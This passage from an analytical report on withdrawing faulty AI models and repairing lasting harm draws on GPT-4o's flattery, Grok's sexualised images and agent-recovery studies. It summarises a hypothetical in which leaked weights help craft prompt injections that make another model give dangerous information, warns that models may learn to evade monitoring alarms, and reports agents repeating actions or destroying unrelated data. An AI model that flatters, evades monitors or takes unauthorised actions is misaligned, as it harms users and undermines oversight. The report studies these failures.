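Meta probably spent most of that time deciding whether to withdraw the feature. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, Reuters) reported that the critics included a Hollywood union. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the feature at first, according to Geo News. Meta had designed the feature and knew how it worked, so it would have learned little from better monitoring. It took three days to accept that the critics were right, or at least that it could not keep the feature against their objections. Those days count as detection time because until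 the Friday Meta did not think it had to withdraw anything.

Meta removed only Muse Image's tagging feature, and the model stayed in use in the Meta AI app, so reports that Meta "pulled" it can mislead. According to the OECD monitor's summary, which a language model wrote, withdrawing consent did not remove pictures that people had already made.

### What makes a withdrawal slow

After a developer decides to withdraw a model, its engineers still have to make the change without breaking something else. OpenAI says the GPT-4o rollback took around 24 hours "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the ...". A service of that size runs on many computers, and engineers normally move users in portions so that they can stop if errors appear. A rollback also needs a safe version to return to. If nobody knows whether the previous version has the same fault, the developer may have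 to withdraw that one too.

Withdrawing a model is harder once users depend on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, point out that Microsoft shut down its abusive chatbot Tay in 16 hours and that Meta took down Galactica, a language model that invented facts, in three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Shutting down a model that has been part of companies' software for a year can break their products and drive customers to competitors, and in some industries it can lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect developers to become less willing to withdraw models as more products come to rely on them. They recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, such as an older system or human staff, and giving safety-critical customers priority.

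Some business customers also pin their model, which means they choose a particular version and stay on it. They do this because a new version may phrase its answers differently and break software that relied on the old wording. If the pinned version turns out to be the faulty one, restoring an earlier default doesn't help them. The developer has to move each customer to another version or cut them off.

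Suppose 1,000 businesses have pinned a faulty version and each uses it equally. After the developer warns them, 900 switch within a day, 90 need a week and 10 need a month. The last use comes after 30 days, so the withdrawal time is 30 days even though nine in ten customers switched on the first day. The 100 slower customers account for 930 of the 1,830 days of use after the warning, slightly more than half. Developers can shorten the withdrawal time by writing an emergency right to switch versions into their contracts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing with customers in advance that such restrictions may happen.

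### Measures short of shutting down

A developer with a doubtful model has options between leaving it running and switching it off. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a list of "deployment corrections" from O'Brien and colleagues, who sort them into five groups and say the list draws heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues. Each group leaves a different part of the exposure in place.

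| Group | Examples | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block people who misuse the model, or keep access only for approved customers | Harm to or by everyone who still has access |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications | The same harm at a lower rate |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter dangerous outputs, stop customers from training the model further, limit how far it can act alone | Harm that does not depend on the feature |
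| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, narrow the model to one purpose, cut its access to other software | Harm in the uses that remain, and in banned ones that nobody notices |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power to its computers, delete it, or ban its return until independent reviewers approve | No new use on computers that the developer controls |

Meta's removal of the tagging feature counts as a limit on features. OpenAI's new system prompt also fits best in that category, though the paper does not list system prompt changes.

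A developer can take the milder measures earlier, which may be their greatest advantage. If a few testers feel uneasy about a popular model, the developer will hesitate to shut it down, but it can impose a mild restriction and lift it if the unease proves groundless. On the assumptions used for GPT-4o above, a new system prompt at noon on Saturday, a day and a half before the actual one, would have saved 0.75 full days, three quarters of what an instant rollback on Sunday would have saved. The company could have made this change while still unsure whether a rollback was necessary.

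A limit can also protect dependent users. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour, and people use the extra capacity to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits before lifting the limit again. The exemption is safe only if none of the culprits can get into an exempt account.

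O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some restrictions should trigger automatically where a failure moves fast, and that people should be able to trigger others when the thresholds miss something. The Medicare breach is an obvious candidate for an automatic trigger. A later paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that these measures need thresholds and continuous logging and monitoring. Thresholds are hard to set because a sensitive alarm will interrupt many harmless uses and a tolerant one will miss real failures. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that capable attackers, or the models themselves, may learn to avoid setting off the alarm.

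### Models that anyone can download

Every measure described so far depends on the developer controlling the computers that run the model, and a developer that has published the weights lacks that control. It can delete its download page, but copies remain on other sites and on people's disks. It can also publish a corrected version or change the licence, but each holder decides whether to install the new version, and people who are misusing the model are the least likely to comply with the licence. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that people reach through an interface and call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly released ones.

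Downloaded weights differ from a slow withdrawal because the developer cannot bring about the last use. Withdrawal time, T, ends only when the last holder stops running the model, perhaps because a better one has come along. If the flattering version of GPT-4o had been downloadable, OpenAI could have found the fault on the same Sunday, but the flattery would have continued wherever somebody kept the old files. It would still have been a flow harm, but a rollback could not have ended it, just as a rollback cannot end a stock harm.

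Many people use an open model through a company that runs it for them, and these companies can replace a faulty version if the developer asks. That might end much of the ordinary use within days. It would not stop people who run the model themselves, including those who want it because of the fault.

Developers can also lose control of a model without choosing to, as Meta did when somebody posted its LLaMA weights online. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful with partners who hold a model's weights, and describe a hypothetical case in which one company's leaked weights force another to withdraw a model. The weights of a strong model called OpenModel leak, and people use it to develop prompt injections, which are inputs written to get past another model's safeguards. They use them against Model C, which its developer offers only through an interface, and Model C starts giving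 out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies.

Its developer considers keeping access open for approved customers but fears that attackers could use OpenModel to break into those accounts, so it cuts off everyone. Later it trains its defences against a copy of OpenModel and restores the service, though OpenModel stays in circulation.

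## Calculating what a faster withdrawal saves

A developer that knows the exposure time can estimate how much harm a shorter exposure would have avoided. The formula below counts the flow harm of the extra hours and the harm from lasting effects the model created during them. The formula is a simple one devised for this report, not an established result.

H = K + [f + s·d/(δ − g)] · T

H is the total harm from the failure, before and after withdrawal, and T is the exposure time in hours. The table defines the other symbols and gives their values for an invented failure.

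| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Fixed loss, which no feasible speed of withdrawal would have avoided | 0 |
| f | Flow harm per hour of exposure | 100 |
| s | Lasting effects that the model creates per hour | 10 |
| d | Harm that one lasting effect does per hour | 1 |
| δ | Share of the lasting effects that disappears per hour | 0.01 |
| g | Rate at which the lasting effects multiply per hour | 0 |

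The harm can be measured in any unit, such as dollars or hours of the victims' time. If there is no fair way to convert one kind of harm into another, the developer can do the calculation separately for each.

The term in square brackets is the total harm from one hour of exposure. In that hour the model causes 100 units of flow harm and creates 10 lasting effects. Each effect does 1 unit of harm in its first hour. Because 1 per cent of the remaining effects disappear every hour, an average effect does 0.99 units in its second hour, about 0.98 in its third, and so on. These add up to 100 units, which is d divided by δ. The 10 effects therefore do 1,000 units of harm over their lifetimes, which brings the total for the hour to 1,100.

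Economists value a unit of pollution in much the same way. Newell and Pizer (2000), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, add up the damage that a unit emitted today does in every later period, reducing each period's figure to account for decay. They also discount later harm, giving it less weight. The formula above does not, so an injury next year counts as much as one today.

The formula also assumes that every effect does the same harm, however many others exist. Hoel and Karp use a damage function in which each extra tonne of a pollutant does more harm than the one before. Leaked data often follows the opposite pattern, because the first stranger to read a diagnosis does more damage to the patient's privacy than the thousandth. For such leaks, the formula overstates the harm done in the later hours and understates the harm done in the first few minutes.

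### Three days against one

Suppose the developer withdraws the model from the invented failure after 72 hours, and compare that with a withdrawal after 24 hours.

| | T = 72 hours | T = 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flow harm | 7,200 | 2,400 |
| Harm from lasting effects before withdrawal | 20,700 | 2,700 |
| Harm from lasting effects after withdrawal | 51,300 | 21,300 |
| Total | 79,200 | 26,400 |
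| Share of the total after withdrawal | 65% | 81% |

The harm after withdrawal depends on how many effects still exist at that moment, which is s(1 − e^(−δT))/δ. Withdrawing the model after 72 hours leaves about 513 effects, compared with about 213 after 24 hours, and each causes another 100 units of harm.

The faster withdrawal prevents 52,800 units of harm. If the failure had left no lasting effects, withdrawing the model 48 hours sooner would have prevented only 4,800. Lasting effects therefore make delay more harmful, in this case eleven times as harmful, and give the developer a stronger reason to hurry.

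The last row of the table shows that 81 per cent of the harm under the faster withdrawal came after the model was off. The share is high because the developer acted quickly, which left the effects little time to do harm before the withdrawal. With an even shorter exposure, the share would approach 91 per cent while the total harm fell towards zero. A large share of harm after withdrawal therefore shows that the effects last, but it can't be used to judge whether speed was useful.

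Suppose the fault also exposed a customer database within its first minute, and that this alone did 100,000 units of harm, so K is 100,000. The totals become 179,200 and 126,400 units. The faster withdrawal still saves 52,800 units, but that is now 29 per cent of the harm instead of 67 per cent.

The 67 per cent figure is uninformative because it follows from setting K to zero. The total harm is then proportional to T, so cutting T by two thirds cuts the harm by two thirds, whatever the values of f, s, d and δ. A developer who claims that a faster rollback would have prevented two thirds of the harm has in effect assumed that nothing irreparable happened at the start. That assumption deserves more scrutiny than the exact value of any hourly figure.

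### Effects that multiply

If people copy the effects, g is above zero and each effect leads to more harm. When g is 0.005, the number of effects still falls, but half as fast, and each effect and its copies do 200 units of harm instead of 100. When g is 0.009, they do 1,000 units, and an hour of exposure causes 10,100 units.

The formula works only while g is smaller than δ. If the two are equal, the number of effects never shrinks, and if g is larger, the number keeps rising after the withdrawal. Either way, the total grows without limit. The two are equal, at zero, when effects neither fade nor spread, as with a published diagnosis that strangers keep for good.

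The developer can still estimate the harm by counting only what occurs within a chosen period. Suppose δ is 0.01 and g is 0.012, so the effects grow by 0.2 per cent an hour. One effect and its copies then do about 1,600 units of harm in 30 days and about 37,000 in 90 days. An hour of delay adds a very large amount of harm in such a case. The estimate depends almost entirely on the length of the period, so the developer should state the period next to the result.

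### Losses that happen all at once

Some faults do no damage for days and then a great deal in one event. An agent with more permissions than it should have may work normally until it wipes a customer's records. If the chance of such an event is the same in every hour, and λ stands for that hourly rate, the probability that it has happened by time T is

1 − e^(−λT).

The effect of a faster withdrawal depends on the size of λ.

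| Hourly rate λ | Chance of the loss within 72 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 91% | 9.5% |

For a rare event, cutting T from 72 hours to 24 removes about two thirds of the risk. For a likely one, it removes almost none, because the loss will probably have happened on the first day, and only a withdrawal within an hour or so helps much. The cut produces its largest drop in probability between these extremes, from 81 to 42 per cent at a λ of about 0.023.

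To include the event in the formula, the developer adds L(1 − e^(−λT)) to H, where L is the size of the loss. If L is a million units and λ is 0.001, the faster withdrawal cuts the expected loss from about 69,500 units to 23,700. That saving is nearly as large as the one in the invented failure. But this average is a poor guide if the loss would ruin somebody, because the victim suffers either all of it or none.

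The risk also adds up over a series of failures. A developer that has thirty such faults and withdraws each within 24 hours has 720 hours of exposure in total. At a λ of 0.001, the chance that at least one of them leads to the large loss is 51 per cent.

These calculations assume that something other than the loss reveals the fault. If the company learns that its agent can delete the live database because the agent has just done so, the records are gone even if the developer withdraws the agent within ten seconds. A faster withdrawal can then prevent only a second deletion, so the first belongs in K.

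Usually a fault could first show up through either minor signs or the large loss. Suppose that minor signs that would make the developer withdraw the model arrive at an hourly rate μ, independently of the loss. The chance that the loss comes first is then λ/(λ + μ), even if withdrawal takes no time. If λ is 0.001 and a minor sign arrives every 50 hours on average (μ = 0.02), the loss comes first in about 5 per cent of cases. If minor signs are as rare as the loss, it comes first in half of them. Stein-Perlman expects people to notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, which amounts to assuming that μ is much larger than λ. That may well be true of ordinary misuse, but it is unlikely to hold for an attacker who stays quiet until everything is ready.

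### Is speed valuable, and is it enough?

A developer judging its response to a failure has to ask separately whether speed is valuable and whether it is enough. Speed is valuable if the harm it avoids outweighs the downsides of acting fast, including the trouble a hasty withdrawal causes users. It is enough if the harm that remains even with the fastest withdrawal the developer can manage is tolerable.

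With K at 100,000, the faster withdrawal is worth as much as it was with K at zero, so the developer should be willing to pay as much for it. However, no withdrawal can bring the harm below 100,000 units. If the most harm that anyone could accept is 50,000 units, a faster withdrawal still reduces the harm, but not to an acceptable level.

The formula also gives the longest acceptable exposure, which is M minus K, divided by the harm per hour, where M is the limit. For the invented failure, with K at zero and M at 50,000, this is about 45 hours. A developer that needs 60 hours to notice a fault would exceed the limit even if it could withdraw the model instantly.

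The same method works for a single large loss. If people will accept a 1 per cent chance of it, the longest exposure they can allow is −ln(0.99)/λ. That is ten hours if λ is 0.001 per hour, and six minutes if λ is 0.1 per hour, which is too short to hold a meeting about whether to act.

Deciding what is tolerable is a moral and political judgement, and the people at risk should have a say in it. A developer that sets M for itself will be tempted to choose a value that its current withdrawal speed already meets.

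### Three million images in eleven days

The best-documented case of lasting effects piling up while a model stayed in use involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on X, the social network xAI owns, where it can alter photographs on request. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in pictures, most of them women, and it posted the results publicly.

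The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made 3,002,712 sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, or about 190 a minute. The Center, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced. With the help of an AI tool, it counted 12,995 of them as sexualised, or 65 per cent, and scaled that share up to the total. It also found 101 images in the sample that appeared to show sexualised children, which scales up to about 23,000.

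With a sample that large, chance moves the 65 per cent by less than a percentage point. Sampling error matters more for the images of children, because the 101 in the sample are compatible with a total between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image is a larger source of doubt. The Center counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and it did not examine the requests or the original pictures, so it cannot tell how many of the people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised. The three million is an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of victims may be much lower.

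A separate estimate is lower but of the same order. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that 1.8 million or more of 4.4 million images from the nine days starting 31 December were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The agreement is reassuring because Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January.

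These counts give the formula's s, the number of lasting effects per hour. The Center's count works out to about 11,400 images an hour and the newspaper's to about 8,300. At those rates, stopping the images a day sooner would have prevented about 200,000 to 270,000 of them.

Grok didn't make the images at a steady rate. Conger and colleagues report that it posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before 31 December and 4.4 million in the nine days after. The surge came after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. If the two totals are comparable, the first two of the Center's eleven days produced only about 4 per cent of the images. A developer that used the average rate would expect 18 per cent, and would therefore understate what it could have saved by acting before the surge. Faults that users enjoy exploiting will often follow this pattern, because users tell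 each other about them.

It is also unclear when the exposure ended. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (the two reports differ), and about a week later said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app was still undressing people in pictures. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform. That material was a lasting effect of the original failure if it dated from January, but if people had made it since, the exposure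 had never ended.

### How fast lasting effects fade

The images also give a rough measure of how quickly such material disappears. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The images were then about 7 to 17 days old. If they disappeared at a constant proportional rate, half of the remaining images would have gone every four to nine days.

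That figure is probably at the fast end of the range for images. X had stronger reasons to remove these pictures than any others, and the count covers only posts on X, not copies people saved or posted elsewhere. The saved copies may never disappear.

Changed beliefs are the lasting effect that researchers have measured most carefully. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for policy positions in conversations with British volunteers that lasted a median of 14 minutes. In September 2026, a median of ten months later, they asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. If it faded at a constant rate, it halved about every three and a half months, though the margin of error on the 1.9 points allows anything from two months to five.

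The effect almost certainly did not fade at a constant rate. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, far less than 1 per cent would have remained after ten months, but the later study measured 14 per cent. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the change fades within weeks and some of it lasts much longer.

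This matters because the formula puts the harm from one effect at d/δ, where 1/δ is how long the effect lasts on average. The one-month result implies an average of about one month, and the ten-month result implies about five. A developer that followed its users for only a month and assumed a constant decay rate could underestimate the lasting harm by a factor of five.

In a separate experiment, other volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give, but the original donations had still been made. Because a belief can fade after someone has acted on it, a developer needs separate decay rates for the belief and the act.

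Shorter studies have found changes that did not fade measurably. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people readier to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. Given the margin of error, the effect could still have shrunk by about half, so the result doesn't justify setting δ to zero. In the experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), chatbots shifted people's moral leanings. Over two weeks, the shift towards judging acts by rules weakened, but the shift towards judging them by consequences did not weaken significantly. Each group had only about 60 people, so a modest decline could have gone undetected.

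Code seems to last longer than opinions. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code, written by people and by AI agents, after developers had accepted them into 215 open-source projects. Programmers later changed or deleted 24 per cent of the lines from assistants that work under a developer's supervision, such as GitHub Copilot, and 38 per cent of those from Devin, a more independent agent. The study followed the unchanged lines for a median of 218 days. At a constant rate, half of the supervised assistants' lines would be changed or deleted in about a year and a half. Half of the lines that changed at all did so within about 40 days, so here too the rate is faster at the start.

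Most of those lines were presumably fine, and programmers change good code as well as bad. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked only at flaws. They ran automated checkers on code before and after each change by an AI assistant, recorded 484,366 new problems, and searched for them in the latest version of each project. Of those they could track, 22.7 per cent were still there. Nearly nine in ten of the recorded problems were matters of style and upkeep, which hurt the programmers more than anybody else. We can't calculate a decay rate from the share that remained, because some problems were much older than others and some may have disappeared only because somebody deleted the file.

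The table converts the measurements that allow it into half-lives, on the rough assumption that decay is constant.

| Lasting effect | Source | Share remaining | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of children in public posts on X | Holyrood, from the Center's count | 29% after 7 to 17 days | 4 to 9 days |
| Change in political attitude | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 36–42% after 1 month | About 3 weeks |
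| Change in political attitude | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14% after 10 months | About 3.5 months |
| Lines of code from supervised assistants | Rahman and colleagues | 76% after about 7 months | About 18 months |

All of these are longer than the half-life in the invented failure, where a δ of 0.01 an hour halves the effects in about three days. At the ten-month rate for attitudes, about 0.00027 an hour, the 10 effects created in one hour would do about 37,000 units of harm instead of 1,000. An hour of delay can therefore do more harm than in the invented example, if the effects do as much harm per hour as the example assumes.

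### What nobody has measured

The largest gap is that none of these studies measures d, the harm that one lasting effect does per hour. The Grok figures count only images, and an image that nobody looks at does much less harm than one that reaches the victim's employer. Hackenburg and his co-authors measured how far opinions moved, but changing an opinion is harmful only if the new one is worse. Flow harm has the same problem. OpenAI knows roughly how many people used the flattering GPT-4o, but there is no published estimate of how much an hour of flattery harmed them.

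None of them measures g either. To measure it, researchers would have to follow individual images or false claims and count the copies, including those in private messages, which they can't see. The decay rate for AI-written code also leaves out copies, since it counts only the original lines and not those that other programmers pasted into their own work.

The hourly rate of large losses, λ, is probably the hardest to estimate. Estimating it requires counting both the losses and the hours in which one could have happened, but incident databases record only the losses. For a kind of loss that has never occurred, the data can give at most an upper limit. If a fault has run for 3,000 hours without the loss, a λ much above 0.001 is unlikely, but a developer that means to withdraw the model within a day can't collect 3,000 hours of evidence about the fault.

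A developer that lacks most of these numbers can still use the formula to work out how large an unknown would have to be to change the decision. In the invented failure, the lasting effects of an hour's delay equal the flow harm when d is 0.1, a tenth of the assumed value. If the developer is confident that the true d is higher, it knows that flow harm is the smaller part of the total, even though it can't calculate the total.

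## Repairing the harm that remains

The harm that remains after a withdrawal calls for repair, which means removing or reversing the lasting effects, or compensating the people who suffer from them. In the formula, a faster withdrawal shortens the exposure time T, while removing the effects sooner raises the decay rate δ.

In the invented failure, lasting effects did 51,300 units of harm after the withdrawal at 72 hours. Removing them all at that moment would have prevented all of that harm, nearly as much as withdrawing the model two days sooner would have prevented. A slower clean-up that doubled the decay rate, from 1 to 2 per cent an hour, would have prevented about 25,700 units. If it had begun a week late, it would have prevented only about 4,800, because four fifths of the effects would already have disappeared by themselves.

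Effects that last longer leave more time for repair. Suppose the coding assistant's thousand insecure login checks disappear as slowly as other AI-written code, with a half-life of about 18 months, and an intruder is equally likely to exploit a check on any day it exists. A team that starts rewriting the checks a month after the withdrawal and finishes a month later prevents more than nine tenths of the harm that remained at withdrawal.

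### The steps of a repair

The login checks also show what a full repair involves.

1. Find the effects. The developer searches its logs for every answer that contained the insecure check and works out which customers received one.
2. Reach the people affected. It tells those customers what to look for, and they warn their own users if an intruder may already have got in.
3. Reverse or replace. Programmers rewrite each check. Where they can't restore the old situation, they supply a substitute, such as new passwords for users whose old ones an intruder may have copied.
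4. Compensate. The developer pays for what the rewriting doesn't put right, including the programmers' time and any stolen money.
5. Check. Somebody confirms that the insecure checks are gone, that the repair broke nothing else, and that nobody has copied a check into another program.

The first warning should go out before the search is complete. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the Medicare breach to "validating and investigating the facts", and Anthony Albanese called the way it gave notice unacceptable. Validation makes sense for a full account of what an agent did, but the portal's owner could have started fixing the weakness as soon as it knew about it.

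A developer can switch off its own model by itself, but most repair happens in other people's systems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) analyses AI supply chains, in which one firm provides a model, another adapts it and a third sells the finished product. An update to the model can introduce an error into the product without the seller knowing or being able to reverse it. The seller can blame the model and the provider can blame how the seller used it, so the injured person may be sent back and forth between them.

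Hopkins and colleagues distinguish halting a harm, returning the victim to their earlier state, and paying compensation. For each, the necessary parties must have the technical and legal means, and must either agree to act or be compelled to. The argument is conceptual, but it fits the login checks well. One company can halt the harm from new checks with a single decision, but removing the old checks takes work by up to a thousand customers, some of whom will ignore the email.

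### Five classes of action

How reversible an effect is depends on the action that caused it. In *Can You Undo It?*, a November preprint, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes for the actions of AI agents. They rated 536 tools, which are single functions an agent can call, such as "read file" or "create table". The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

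| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
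| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or destruction without a copy | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

Most of the tools only read, but 115 of the 203 that change something (57 per cent) are in the irreversible class. These are counts of tools, not uses, and an agent may read a thousand files for every message it sends. The system puts any tool it doesn't recognise into R4, for the same reason that a developer should count unexamined effects as lasting.

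The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating in this review, 75 kept their draft class, 67 moved to a less reversible one and six moved to a more reversible one. Of the 31 tools drafted as restorable, 30 moved to R2, R3 or R4, while 30 of the 34 drafted as irreversible kept their class.

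One author's review with AI suggestions can't establish which set of ratings is right, and Waghmare and Sufi don't treat it as a measure of accuracy. But it does suggest that "restorable" is the label most open to doubt. An action must meet several conditions to be rated restorable, and a reviewer who doubts any of them will lower its rating.

### A wrong price and a wrong email

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A detailed log can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the other two.

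Suppose an agent at a wholesaler overwrites 40 prices in the company's price file at 9 a.m., and five minutes later emails one customer the discounts the company has negotiated with another.

At ten past nine, the price file meets all three conditions. The company's storage system keeps old versions, the agent's account has permission to restore them, and only staff can open the file. By eleven, the file hasn't changed, but the edit is harder to repair because a salesperson has quoted one of the wrong prices to a customer. Restoring the file still corrects the prices, but the company must also either honour the quote or withdraw it and apologise.

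The email meets the first condition, since the company has the exact text, the address and the time. It fails the second because the agent can't delete a message from another firm's mailbox. Even if the recipient deletes it, the email fails the third condition, because the buyer has read the rival's discounts and can use them in the next negotiation.

Disclosure is the hardest case because restoration puts back something that is missing, and after a disclosure nothing is missing. The wholesaler still has its list of discounts, but one more person knows them, and no backup changes that. A company that lacks a backup or a permission could have arranged it beforehand, and someone else may still have a copy or the right access. After a disclosure, the company has to influence what the recipient does, for instance by asking for a promise not to forward the email, or make the information worthless.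 The wholesaler could make its list worthless by renegotiating the discounts, at some cost, but a patient's diagnosis can't be changed in this way.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message later, and a company that adapts the ratings may not lower this one. But a change that merely triggers a notification keeps the class it would have without the notification. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar could therefore count as restorable even if guests had already received automatic notices. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A developer listing the effects of a failure can avoid the problem by listing the notice separately.

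### When restoring the old state destroys newer work

Restoring a file exactly can still do harm if somebody has worked on it since the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. They applied an agent's edit to a file, sometimes followed it with a second writer's change, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| Later change | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the changes |
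|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

They ran each combination on four versions of the file and got the same result every time. Restoring the saved copy therefore erased the later work in all eight cases where there was any. Anyone who checked the repair by comparing the file with the saved copy would find a perfect match and conclude that the repair had succeeded.

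The database tests produced the same kind of loss. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the testers removed the table to undo the agent's action. In both trials, this returned the database to its original state but deleted the other person's row.

Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code, failed in a different way. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the command to step back one version removed the colleague's change from the current version and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

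The effect of an action depends as much on its surroundings as on the action itself, so a tool called "close tab" has no single correct class. When the testers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple box and then reopened it, the text came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

All of these tests used invented files and databases, with only two or four versions of each, which Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims. A developer can't use them to estimate how often a repair will erase somebody's work. For that, the developer would need to know how often people edit a file between the mistake and the repair, which depends mostly on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. Waghmare and Sufi also ran the changes one after another, so the tests leave out the harder case where a colleague is typing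 while the repair runs.

### Agents that add harm while recovering

Developers can't always rely on an agent to repair its own mistakes. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied what agents do after a half-finished action. Many agents write blocks of code that make several changes in a row, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, saving an address and placing the order. If the third step fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent receives only an error message. It then rewrites the block and runs it again, often repeating the steps that worked.

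The study used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail, payment and other applications. Trofimov and Novikov collected 1,917 episodes in which a block of code had failed after making at least one apparent change, and drew 200 at random, half from models released before 2025 and half from later ones. They replayed each episode and saved the databases before the failed block, right after it and at the end of the run. Two language models then independently judged whether the agent's later actions had changed anything that the task didn't allow. An author reviewed the disagreements that remained and every case judged harmful.

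The databases confirmed a half-finished action in 145 of the 200 episodes, and the judges could determine the outcome in 143 of those. The agent did further harm in 30 of those 143, or 21 per cent. Weighted to represent all 1,917 episodes, the estimate is 24.6 per cent (margin of error 15.6 to 34.4). In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In four, it destroyed something unrelated to the task, for instance by emptying a cart the user had filled before the run. In the other six, it made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

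None of the 30 agents had repaired the harm by the end of the run. Trofimov and Novikov also report that 49 of 51 harmful recoveries went unrepaired, but this larger group includes 21 episodes where the databases hadn't confirmed a half-finished action. Most of those involved files, mail or payments, which the saved copies covered only in part. Both counts measure whether the damage remained when the run ended. The agents had tasks to finish and nobody stepped in to correct them, so the counts show how rarely repair happens without intervention, but not how hard it would have been.

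These results also don't describe the newest agents. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for 77 of the 143 episodes, only nine of the 200 involved a model from 2026, and nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping application. The authors also point out that some of the new mistakes might have happened without the failed block.

Their attempts to detect the harm are useful for the last step of a repair, because they show that a check that finds no damage is reassuring only if it covered the places where damage could be. A rule that searched for repeated actions found 75 per cent of the duplicates but only 41 per cent of all the harm, because a wrong order placed for the first time is not a repeat. Their own instrument at first skipped large tables, so it found no change in any shopping cart, and they initially labelled seven episodes harmless because the saved copies left out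 the tables that the agent had written to.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, created faults on purpose and compared ways of recovering from them. When they interrupted four multi-step tasks halfway, three methods never succeeded: retrying, labelling each request so that the service could recognise a repeat, and keeping a private log of the agent's actions. A fourth, which checked the actual state before retrying, succeeded in 25.89 per cent of the runs that the agents could have completed without the fault. It always worked on one task and always failed on the other three, in one case because a leftover lock file blocked further changes and the method could not remove it.

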